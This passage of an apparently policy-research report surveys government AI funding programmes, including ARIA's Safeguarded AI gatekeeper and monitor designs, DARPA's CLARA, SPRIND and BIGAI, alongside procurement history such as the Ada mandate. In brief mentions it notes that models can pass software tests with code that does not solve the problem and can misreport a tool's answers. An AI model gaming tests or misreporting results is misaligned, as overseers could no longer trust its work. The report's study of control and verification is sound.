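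A funder could try the same thing in the other direction, with tests that reward proofs, readable decisions or learning from very few examples. But nobody can stop people from entering neural networks. A neural system won the ARC contest the year before Case and Danger entered, even though the puzzles seem ideal for program synthesis. If a funder wants programs to win, the test has to require something only a program can provide, such as a proof that covers every input, though a neural network may well write that program.

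### CIFAR and the researchers who kept working on neural networks

By the early 2000s, neural networks had become unpopular. Training them was slow and could settle on a poor solution, so researchers often had to start again with different settings. Rival methods were easier to train and had better mathematical guarantees.

In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian institute that brings together researchers from different universities, to launch a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). Yann LeCun, who had designed the 1989 network that AlexNet resembled, was a long-standing member. Hinton directed the programme until 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The programme is now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, and CIFAR has renewed it four times, most recently in 2025.

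The results look impressive. Hinton and two of his students built AlexNet. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. CIFAR credits the programme with providing "connective tissue" between its members. But because the programme's yearly budget is uncertain, it can't be cited as proof that a tiny grant can change a whole field.

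Hinton says he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. If that move led to the Toronto group that built AlexNet, the fellowship may have been CIFAR's most important contribution, seventeen years before the programme began. A funder could hardly have planned for this, but it fits the evidence from other fields that long-term support for people is more likely to work than paying established researchers to change subject.

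Other funders also supported neural networks. DARPA funded them for eight years from 1988, and Hinton spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a research unit in London. DARPA returned in 2009 with a programme on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. CIFAR's support therefore mattered most in the five years from 2004, when there was little other support. Work from that period may also have contributed to DARPA's return. Alspector and Dietterich name a network that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2006 as the best example of deep learning when the new programme began.

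CIFAR matters less in Koch and Peterson's account. They argue that deep learning took over because it could use large datasets and faster chips, not because of any major intellectual advance. The video game industry would have produced graphics chips anyway, and ImageNet came from academics who paid online workers to label over a million pictures. With both available, somebody would probably have tried a large neural network before long.

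But that person would have needed to know how to train one, which was a rare skill in 2012. Without CIFAR, the delay might have been one year or ten, and no evidence narrows it down much. It seems clear that the programme helped to keep experienced people working on networks until the chips and the data arrived, but did not make networks the dominant approach.

Supporters of program-based AI could hope for something similar. As language models make programs and proofs easier to produce, a small group with deep experience of specifications and proof tools could suddenly become very valuable, as Hinton's group did. Unlike in Hinton's case, its breakthrough would depend on language models, the dominant approach.

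### Choosing a design, a measure or a group of people

| | Fifth Generation | DARPA's benchmarks | CIFAR's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make logic programming the basis of future computers | Measure progress in speech and language research | Support research on neural networks |
| Money | ¥54 billion over eleven years | A small budget at first | Yearly budget uncertain |
| Mechanism | One laboratory built the language, machines and software | Shared data, neutral scoring and open methods | A lasting network of researchers |
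| Result | Working systems and trained people, but few users | Statistics replaced hand-written rules | Members helped to start the deep learning boom |
| Likely course without it | Less logic programming, but the same ordinary computers | The same change, probably some years later | A later boom, by an unknown margin |

ICOT had to be right about the language, the hardware and the applications, and its mistake about the hardware was enough to keep the rest from spreading. DARPA let teams bring their own methods, so it did not have to pick the right one, but it also could not choose which one won. If the rule-based system had scored higher in 1987, the same contest would have strengthened the rule-based approach.

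CIFAR took the smallest risk, and its approach is the easiest to copy. A single programme manager can do something similar inside a much larger programme. In Alspector and Dietterich's history, the computer scientist Daphne Koller recalls that a DARPA manager whose programme relied mainly on symbolic logic gave her some money to try probabilistic methods instead. These methods worked well enough that DARPA built them into its next programme.

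These cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember CIFAR's programme because neural networks won. If ten funders each support a different unfashionable approach and one approach eventually takes over, historians will write about that one. Patient support will then seem to work, even though a new funder's chance of success is one in ten. Failures get less attention. For example, DARPA gave the leading symbolic AI laboratories two to three million dollars a year for three decades, with few conditions, and the approach still lost its dominance.

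Public money also went much further then. In 1963 DARPA gave MIT a grant of $2.2 million, which Koch and Peterson put at over $20 million in 2023 prices. That is about what ARIA now spends on Safeguarded AI in a year, and it went to a single university at a time when AI was a tiny field. Even in the early 1970s, DARPA could gather the 20 or 30 researchers who mattered most in one room to plan its next projects.

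DARPA could make researchers accept a test they found childish because many of them had no alternative. Today a researcher who dislikes a government's benchmark can join a company that pays better and has far more computing power. Koch and Peterson think large technology companies began to replace government as the main outside influence on AI after 2012. A new benchmark could still succeed without much money, as ImageNet did, but only if companies wanted to compete on it. A government has more power to set requirements where it is also a major customer, as the American armed forces were for early microchips.

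## Current government programmes for alternatives to scaled neural networks

Britain, the United States, Germany and China all fund AI research that departs in some way from scaling. All of their programmes make some use of neural networks, and none tries to build a rival system from the hardware up, as the Fifth Generation project did. ARIA's Safeguarded AI comes closest to what supporters of program-based AI want. It has also changed the most, because frontier models improved faster than its founder expected.

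### ARIA's original plan

David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the programme's first director, wanted to put a "gatekeeper" between powerful AI and the world. As his 2024 thesis for ARIA describes it, a gatekeeper would let an AI agent act only within limits that people had agreed on, and only with a proof that the agent would respect them. Building one would take three kinds of work:

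1. Frontier models help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe.
2. Frontier models search for a proof that an AI controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit. A simple program, itself verified, checks the proof.
3. A training process turns a frontier model into a controller whose behaviour is easier to prove things about.

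Suppose a grid's specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in the next hour, and a neural network proposes discharging a large battery. If the gatekeeper can prove that the risk stays within that limit, the battery discharges. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, which may waste more electricity but has stronger guarantees.

This would have been a hybrid in the strict sense, because the network's proposal could go ahead only with a proof. But neural networks would still handle most of the tasks, including drafting the model and finding the proof. Dalrymple rejected the idea, common among AI's pioneers, that people could write down the complexity of the world by hand. He wanted to change the conditions under which people use neural networks, not to replace them.

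ARIA organised the programme around three objections. The first was that nobody could specify safety in the real world, so one strand would build tools for writing such specifications. The second was that a provably safe system could not compete, so the machine-learning strand would train a controller that beat existing ones in simulation. The third was that companies would adopt mainstream AI regardless, so the applications strand would try to get at least one organisation to use a gatekeeper in its daily operations.

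A working demonstration was only half of the plan. Dalrymple also hoped to create a scientific consensus that the safe route was feasible, which would give rivals a reason to agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. He supported this with a model of two players who each choose between mainstream AI and the safe design. For *T* years the safe design earns only a fraction *f* of what mainstream AI would, and after that it earns the full amount. If *d* is today's value of £1 received *T* years from now, the safe design is worth this share of mainstream AI:

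*f* × (1 − *d*) + *d*

The thesis discounts the future at 5.33% a year, which was the American central bank's interest rate at the time. That gives these values:

| What the players believe | Years needed | Fraction earned meanwhile | Value compared with mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's estimate of opinion in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| Opinion after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
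| The truth, if the programme succeeds | 10 | 17% | 66% |

At 23%, the players do not want an agreement. At 54% or 66%, each is willing to choose the safe design if it expects the other to do the same. These inputs are guesses, and the thesis gives the last fraction as 20% in one place and 17% in another. But in this arithmetic, time matters far more than early income. A safe design that earned nothing for ten years would still be worth 59%. The plan was therefore highly vulnerable to frontier developers speeding up.

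### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning strand, nearly a third of the programme's budget, and intended to give it all to one non-profit. The non-profit would have needed strict security, because methods that make an AI follow any specification also make that AI easier to misuse. According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams received funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

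ARIA invited those proposals in a call dated June 2025, and stopped the contest that autumn. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published in November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had given the same result. He had come to think ARIA would probably find no proposal worth funding, because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities "by default". When he mentioned this to ARIA's technology chief, the chief asked why they shouldn't stop at once.

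He understandably thought an £18 million project would be overtaken, since Anthropic alone was spending more than that on research computing every day in early 2026.

ARIA changed the applications strand soon afterwards. It had funded a first round of projects on physical systems, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. It let these projects finish but dropped the larger second round. ARIA explains on its programme page that the strand had rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which events had since falsified. If anyone can download a powerful model and run it without a gatekeeper, a safer way of selling access to such models removes much less of the risk.

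### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann acknowledged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, at least in time to be useful. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, and the £18 million has gone into verification tools.

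ARIA is designing these tools for large numbers of AI agents that write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. The agents need a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as computer chips and epidemics. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for a database industry. The agents would store their work in a database that can reject any new entry whose proof fails, so other agents can build on existing entries without checking them again.

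As agents take over the search for proofs, mistakes become more likely to be in the specification and its assumptions, so ARIA is also paying for software that helps people find gaps in them. Before the pivot, Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* put the budget for the database and this software at £14.2 million. It lists another £3.4 million for social scientists studying questions such as how a community should decide on an acceptable level of risk.

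The underlying mathematics is the part a company would be least likely to fund. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on theory, mostly at British universities. Many use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. At least eleven of the 22 were still active in September 2026, and at least seven had closed.

The new applications strand has £20 million for cybersecurity. ARIA argues in its call for proposals that attackers have the advantage today because defenders must protect every entry point while an attacker needs only one. If a program were proven to behave only as intended, an attacker would have no bug to find. An attacker could still trick an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

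ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, with about £2.5–3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack it. They work in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it has certain security properties.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it. It has been able to see the blue team's work throughout.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on a new target with ARIA.

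The red team is there because a proof doesn't cover attacks that the specification leaves out. The short cycles let ARIA choose harder targets whenever the models improve, which is a sensible response to what happened to the machine-learning strand.

The plan depends heavily on those models. Verifying the seL4 operating-system core took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. A blue team of four working for fifteen months has five person-years, enough for about 1,700 lines at that pace. A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, cited in the call, gives good reason to expect AI to help. Ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, but only 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, and 27% in the proof language Lean.

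ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Fifteen months is about eight cycles, so computing could cost £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical award. Much of that money would presumably go to the companies whose models the teams use. The first projects were due to start in September 2026. According to ARIA's funding page, the first round of applications has closed and the agency will announce the winners in the coming months.

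### Whether the pivot was a success

ARIA is supposed to fund work that would probably not happen without it, and it stopped the machine-learning strand because Dalrymple thought the results would come anyway. By that test, cancelling was the right decision, and ARIA made it before handing over the main grant. Later events have partly confirmed his view. Within a year, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries without help from a specialised British laboratory.

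But the cancelled strand would have trained controllers for physical systems, with guarantees about what would happen in the world, which is harder than proving things about code. Success at verifying code libraries does not show that frontier models can do this too. ARIA also gave up the chance to create a secure non-profit laboratory whose board would have had a duty to decide whether a release would benefit humanity, and better commercial models do not replace such an institution.

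Dalrymple described the new relationship with industry as a "win-win". ARIA will release its tools openly, and frontier developers can use them to set training tasks, such as writing a firewall with a proof that it works. A model can sometimes pass ordinary software tests with code that doesn't solve the problem, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat because the proof must show that the code is correct in every case. The next generation of models should then be better at writing proofs, which makes ARIA's tools more useful.

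This is good for anyone who wants more verified software but awkward for people who hoped to displace scaling, since the same public money gives developers a better way to train neural networks. It fits the evidence from medicine and defence that research often benefits fields the funder did not have in mind.

The case for the pivot therefore depends on what one wanted from the programme. The pivot gave up the outcome that would have changed AI most, an agreement to deploy powerful systems only through gatekeepers. A £59 million programme was always unlikely to secure that agreement, and keeping the machine-learning strand would not have stopped other developers from releasing their models. The programme's remaining goals are easier to achieve, and progress in frontier AI makes them easier still.

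Frontier developers were already working on making models better at mathematics and code, and ARIA took nearly two years to get from its thesis to choosing a team. This suggests that a public programme that slow should avoid work the developers are likely to do anyway and fund what better networks do not provide, such as a shared language for specifications. However, this is only one case, and most of what is known about it comes from ARIA.

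The new plan could fail the same test if developers soon verify important software routinely, because most of what the cybersecurity teams produce would then have existed anyway. The teams would have to justify their cost by choosing systems that companies neglect, or by getting water and power companies to install the verified software.

### DARPA's CLARA

Benjamin Grosof manages the CLARA programme for DARPA. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) told potential applicants that he wanted to "turn the industry paradigm inside-out". He objects to adding a reasoning tool to a language model because the model still controls the process. It can misinterpret the question before using the tool or misreport the answer afterwards, and nobody can trace how it reached a decision. CLARA is looking for systems in which logic is part of the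 learning itself.

One existing example is DeepProbLog, which trains neural networks together with logical rules. Suppose it receives pictures of two handwritten digits and learns only that they add up to 8. One network thinks that the first digit is a 3 (80% likely) or a 5 (20%). Another thinks the second is a 5 (90%) or a 3 (10%). A rule for addition combines these guesses:

- 3 and 5: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
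- 5 and 3: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Probability that the sum is 8: 0.74

Training adjusts the networks to push 0.74 closer to 1, so they learn to read digits without labels for individual digits. The rule for addition doesn't change during training, and anyone can read it. A chatbot that uses a calculator doesn't learn from it in this way.

Combining logic with probability quickly becomes computationally demanding. A system needs 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with 181 digits, to describe every possible combination of 600 yes-or-no facts. If the facts fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or about 61,000. Grosof wants teams to look for this kind of structure. CLARA's targets require that a system's answer time grow no faster than a polynomial in the amount of knowledge it uses, which rules out methods whose running time doubles with every added fact.

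In the first phase, a system must also combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning, prove its conclusions, and make no more errors than the best existing system. It must present its explanations in small steps, with no more than ten parts at a time. In the second phase, it must add another kind of machine learning and need less training data than its rivals. If teams met all these targets on realistic tasks, they would refute the common belief that checkable AI has to perform worse.

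Grosof's evidence that rules can work in practice comes from a 2015 pilot he helped run on an American banking regulation. The rule-based system was about 1,000 times faster than checking transactions largely by hand and gave about a hundredth as many false alarms. But the pilot did not compare it with a modern neural network, and a written regulation is unusually easy to turn into rules.

Military uses are harder. One of Grosof's examples is a targeting system that must not fire too close to a school bus. In his sketch, a neural network could recognise targets and a logic program could enforce the rules of engagement. The logic can guarantee that the system never approves a strike near anything it has identified as a school bus, but not that the network will recognise the bus. A more tightly integrated system might make fewer such mistakes, because the rules help to train the network, but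 the proof still starts from the network's output.

It is also unclear how far DARPA will test the explanations on people. It defines assurance partly as "strong explainability to humans", but told applicants that only its independent evaluators might need to plan for ethical approval of research on human subjects. If the evaluators run no such studies, an explanation could meet the target without anyone showing that an officer can follow it.

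An amendment by DARPA (2026) set 16 June 2026 as the award date and 22 June as the start date. It is unclear how many teams won, and for now one can judge only the programme's design. The first phase, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* describes as a feasibility study, lasts fifteen months, so if the dates held, DARPA will assess it around September 2027. The optional second phase, a proof of concept, lasts another nine months.

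That design has a useful feature that ICOT's lacked. Some teams build methods, and separate teams combine them into one software library. At two hackathons, each team must solve a problem using the whole library, so it finds out early whether outsiders can use its work. According to Granted AI, a grant-search website, all the software must be open source and licensed for commercial use. A frontier developer could then adopt the results for free, which is probably the only way awards of this size could affect the leading models.

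### SPRIND's Next Frontier AI

SPRIND set a performance target for Next Frontier AI and let applicants choose the method. They had to propose something at least ten times better than existing AI on at least one important measure, such as how much data or energy it needs. In *The Vision* (2026), SPRIND ruled out incremental improvements to existing designs and said it would not favour any particular technology. It wants Europe to have at least three laboratories that can compete with the world's best.

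The rule counteracts the tendency of grant agencies to favour established methods. It would also have suited some program-based research. Program search can cost very little to run, and programs can sometimes capture a pattern from a handful of examples, so a team could have claimed a tenfold reduction in cost or data.

Yet when SPRIND described the ten winning teams in July 2026, it did not mention program synthesis. The teams' projects include robots that learn how the physical world behaves, systems that learn from live measurements, and models that train on the parameters of other neural networks instead of on text. The projects on designing industrial hardware automatically and on automating science might involve explicit programs. SPRIND names only eight of the teams and describes their methods in a phrase or two, so one of them may use program synthesis, but it is clearly not a theme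 of the programme.

Perhaps few program-based teams applied, or their proposals were weaker. The jury, which includes veterans of frontier laboratories and technology investors, may also have found neural networks easier to judge. In any case, the rule neither requires systems to be checkable nor gives them credit for it. A program that anyone can verify must still be ten times better at something else, such as energy use, to qualify.

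After each of the programme's three stages, the jury decides which teams continue. Teams can keep full ownership of their companies, since SPRIND takes no shares. But the final prize is SPRIND's help in raising up to €1 billion per team from public and private investors, so a team has to become attractive to investors within two years. Private investors have so far made their largest AI investments in neural networks, and a team doing slow research into proofs would find it hard to raise money from them.

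Even €1 billion is only about a tenth of Anthropic's annual spending on research computing at the start of 2026, but it would be enough to test a new approach on a serious scale. If that approach needed a tenth of the data or computing power, the winner would not have to match the frontier developers' budgets. The tenfold rule is therefore a reasonable strategy for a small funder that wants to change how AI works, but poorly suited to one that wants AI to become easier to check.

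### China's BIGAI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed laboratory, objects more openly to large language models. Its director, Zhu Song-Chun, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 to found it. Zhu likens systems that learn from enormous collections of data to parrots, which repeat what they hear after many examples. He has long contrasted this kind of intelligence with that of a crow, which can work out how to use passing cars to crack a nut without being shown how.

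Zhu's alternative is "small data, big tasks". A system should learn from a few examples to do many things, using explicit knowledge of cause and effect, people's intentions and its own goals. In his earlier work on computer vision, Zhu used grammars to break images into parts, much as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words. These structures are easier to inspect than a network's parameters, but they usually depend on statistical learning, so the approach is closer to a hybrid than to pure program synthesis.

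In early 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that carries out household tasks in a simulated home and is supposed to choose some of them for itself. A demonstration like this can show that the parts work together, but it gives little evidence of whether the approach would work outside a simulation or how it would compare with a language model on the same tasks. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether BIGAI is catching up with scaling or just continuing alongside it. The institute does show that a government can support a prominent critic of language models while its country's companies build them.

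### What the programmes could achieve

| Programme | Outcome if it meets its aims | Most likely outcome for program-based AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Hybrid | None, since ARIA abandoned the plan |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 plan | Protected niche | Alternative kept alive |
| CLARA | Hybrid | Alternative kept alive, perhaps with a military niche |
| Next Frontier AI | New kinds of neural network among the leaders | No effect |
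| BIGAI | Hybrid | Alternative kept alive |

The right-hand column is a preliminary judgement, since the programmes are unfinished. None of them aims to replace scaled neural networks, although BIGAI and CLARA would come closest to doing so if their systems proved better at general tasks.

ARIA's cybersecurity work does not make AI itself any more program-based, because a verified firewall is ordinary software. It could still create paying customers for proofs, and the field has mostly lacked such customers. The 2026 thesis also allows for work closer to the original plan, in which an AI controller runs a physical system under the supervision of a monitor and a backup, with a proof covering the whole arrangement. ARIA has not decided whether to open another round of funding for applications in 2027.

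All three Western programmes are short. ARIA's ends in late 2027, CLARA's second phase would finish in mid-2028, and SPRIND's contest ends in autumn 2028. CIFAR, by comparison, has supported research on neural networks for more than twenty years. Ammann says she has yet to answer who will maintain ARIA's tools after 2027. If nobody does, the mathematicians and engineers who learned to build them will probably find work elsewhere, much as ICOT's did.

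CLARA has the clearest route to lasting users, because the defence department it belongs to could buy what its teams produce. Grosof's plans for after the programme include military applications and common standards. If armed forces required a proof before trusting an AI system with a weapon, the field would have a steady customer, whichever approach frontier developers preferred.

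## What purchasing rules and safety regulation have done to technical choices

In the early 1960s, the American armed forces and NASA bought almost every integrated circuit that industry could make, and the chips later became standard in electronics. In the 1980s, the Pentagon told its programmers to use Ada, a language designed for reliable software, but few programmers outside defence adopted it.

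### How missiles and Apollo made chips cheaper

An integrated circuit combines several transistors, the tiny switches inside a computer, on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented it in 1958. The army, navy and air force were each paying for a different way to shrink electronics, and none had picked the integrated circuit, which became the dominant approach. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, reports that Kilby had little military funding, but that the prospect of large orders seems to have worked like a prize.

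NASA announced in 1962 that it would use integrated circuits in the computers that guided the Apollo spacecraft, and the air force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The economist John Tilton estimated how much of the market these and other government orders made up:

| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Sales to the US government | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
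| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

In another series that Mowery prints, the government's share was only 55% in 1965, but it also fell steeply, to 10% by 1978. Its share fell even though it bought more circuits every year, because other customers' purchases grew faster.

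Industrial customers began buying integrated circuits because prices fell sharply. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* reports that the chipmaker Fairchild cut its price to the Apollo project from $120 per circuit in December 1961 to $10 in October 1962. The Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* gives a higher price of $20–30 for the 200,000 circuits in Apollo's computers, but even then the total would have been only $4–6 million. By 1965, an industrial customer could buy some simple circuits for a dollar, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965).

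Circuits became cheaper to make as manufacturers gained experience. Tilton estimated that costs fell by 20–30% each time the total number ever produced doubled. The government bought $111 million of the $140 million worth of circuits sold from 1962 to 1965. If manufacturers had made only the remaining fifth, total production would have doubled about 2.3 fewer times, and a circuit would have cost roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times as much at the end of 1965. This estimate is biased upward because the military paid more per circuit than other customers, so the government's share of circuits was smaller than its share of spending. It is also biased downward because it ignores that private customers would have bought less at the higher price.

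Without the orders, the chip industry would probably still have developed, but some years later, because computer makers would have wanted smaller and more reliable circuits anyway. That is still a large effect for a few hundred million dollars.

The way the government bought also helped. It asked for low weight, low power use and few failures, and left the design to the companies. It required each supplier to share enough knowledge for a second company to make an identical circuit, so techniques spread quickly. It also bought from new companies, which in 1959 received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales. If the government had relied on research grants alone, it would have mostly backed established companies, which together sold less.

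A buyer can influence whether a technology gets developed without being the whole market. When IBM was deciding in the 1950s whether to develop its 650 computer, it expected to sell 250, including 50 to the federal government. Mowery reports that the expected federal sales influenced the decision to go ahead, and IBM eventually sold 1,800.

But this influence was gone once the military share of the chip market had fallen below about 10% and chipmakers were designing for other customers. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to get faster chips for its weapons. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years, but spent nearly $900 million in ten without meeting its objectives.

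### The Pentagon's required programming language

In the 1970s Pentagon contractors were writing software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects, by one widely cited estimate. Often only the original developer could maintain a system. The Pentagon commissioned a new language, Ada, to replace all these languages and encourage better engineering. Ada makes many mistakes easier to catch. For instance, a programmer can declare feet and metres as different types of number, and trying to add one to the other will then produce an error before the program runs.

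The Ada mandate is a close precedent for what some supporters of program-based AI want, although Ada programs do not come with proofs. A powerful buyer, the US Department of Defense, chose a technology because it was more reliable and ordered its suppliers to use it. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) describes what happened.

The Pentagon required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and for most other software in 1987. Its rules exempted off-the-shelf products and software that a contractor would maintain. Any other project needed a waiver to use a different language, granted by a very senior official who had to agree that it would be cheaper over the software's lifetime.

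Officials granted only 31 waivers between 1992 and the review, but the council concluded that many projects had simply ignored the rule. In 1994, only a third of the Pentagon's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. A quarter was in C or C++, neither of which was on the approved list, though some of this code was older than the rule. Other managers used Ada where it made no sense because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. If everyone had obeyed the rule, the officials would not have had the expertise to judge all the waiver requests.

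Outside defence, Ada barely spread. It accounted for about 2% of American software applications, and fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it. The council gives several reasons:

- The first Ada compilers, the tools that turn a program into instructions for a computer, were slow, unreliable and expensive, and they put off early users.
- Makers of commercial software usually supported C first and Ada months or years later, if at all.
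- Few leading universities taught Ada, and programmers worried that learning it would limit their careers.

These same switching costs keep scaling dominant in AI, and the Pentagon's order to use Ada did not remove them. Commercial software had also grown so fast that the Pentagon was no longer a dominant customer. Some companies chose C or C++ for their tools and libraries even after their engineers had judged Ada technically better.

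Ada did gain a niche in commercial aircraft, industrial control and medical instruments, where failures are dangerous and developers have little ready-made software to build on. The council thought Ada gave the Pentagon better weapons software at a lower lifetime cost, and recommended keeping the requirement for that software while dropping it elsewhere. It admitted that the data behind this judgement were incomplete, and two of the companies represented on the committee sold Ada products.

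The council also told the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or drop the requirement. The Pentagon was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing. In April 1997 the official in charge, Emmett Paige, ended the requirement even for weapons (Paige, *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, 1997). Project managers still had to consider Ada, but they no longer needed permission to choose another language. The Pentagon's Ada office, which had a budget of about $4 million, closed the following year, according to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998).

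Resentment may have been one reason. In *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, Harbaugh (1997) passed on an email, apparently from Paige, arguing that dropping the mandate would remove the main source of resentment of the Pentagon's software rules. Harbaugh could not confirm that the email was genuine. In a reply, Robert Dewar, whose company sold Ada tools, described a project director whose team liked Ada but had to convert its software to C++ because a general insisted.

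Dave Wood, who worked for another Ada company, suggested treating a bid to write software in Ada as if it were 20% cheaper. If one contractor bid $10 million to write a program in C and another bid $11 million to write it in Ada, the Pentagon would count the Ada bid as $8.8 million and accept it, spending an extra $1 million. A preference like this gives suppliers a financial reason to switch, and limits how much extra the government can spend if it has chosen the wrong technology. A similar discount for AI systems that come with proofs would be easy to try, but officials would have to define what the proofs must cover, or bidders would prove something trivial.

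Some of Ada's progress had little to do with the mandate. The number of universities and colleges offering Ada courses rose by 47% in under three years in the mid-1990s, as the Pentagon gave out teaching grants and a free compiler became available. Cheap tools might have helped Ada more in 1983 than the order to use it did.

The exemption for off-the-shelf products is the most awkward precedent for AI, because a language model that a government department rents from a frontier developer is an off-the-shelf product. A new rule with the same exemption would not cover the systems that supporters of program-based AI want to replace, while a rule without it would require the department to do without those systems.

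### What a government can demand from AI companies today

The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That would cover about two days of the company's computing costs at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. Other parts of the government buy AI too, but the government's total share of the industry's revenue is clearly far below the 72% it had of the chip market in 1965, and almost certainly well below the 20% that helped to persuade IBM.

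Governments could gain influence as buyers of AI. Federal AI contracts grew more than twelvefold in value between 2022 and 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. But commercial sales have also grown very fast since then, and government purchases would have to grow faster.

In 2026 the Pentagon refused to buy from Anthropic after a dispute over the limits the company placed on its model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared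 its products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days. Defence contractors also may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

In September an appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. In August a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation, made under a different law, unlawful. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

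Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government's actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Yet the company spent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not visibly slow it. The dispute was over who sets the terms of use. The other large American developers also sell scaled neural networks, so a department that replaces Claude with one of their models is still buying the same kind of technology.

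What the government tests for also matters. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon run standard tests of performance, safety and resistance to attack before it buys any AI model, and repeat them once the model is in use. The proposal calls for another $10 million for this testing. The tests could stop the Pentagon from buying a bad system, but they would not favour programs because, like DARPA's benchmarks, they are open to neural networks.

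A government has more power where it is the only buyer and industry sells nothing suitable off the shelf. Ada lasted longest in those areas, such as weapons control and electronic warfare. A requirement for proofs might last there too, but a frontier developer that did not want the government's business could ignore it.

### Credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

Unlike a purchasing rule, which affects only what the government buys, a regulation can bind every company in a market. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse someone credit to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

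For a traditional scorecard this is easy. A scorecard is a short, readable program that gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the reasons: compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose that the pass mark is 300:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
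|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 110 | 125 | 15 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 40 | None |
| Total | 255 | 305 | |

The lender would tell this applicant that they were using too much of their credit limit and had missed payments.

In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment might depend on the applicant's income, the size of the loan and many other factors, rather than being a separate number of points added to a total. Lenders can use statistical methods to estimate how much each factor contributed, but two methods may rank the factors differently, and it is hard to prove that either ranking is right.

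In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule for many lenders, warned that a lender cannot excuse a vague explanation by saying its model is too complex. A lender that cannot find the reasons for a decision may not use the model. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders must not pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if it doesn't reflect the real reason.

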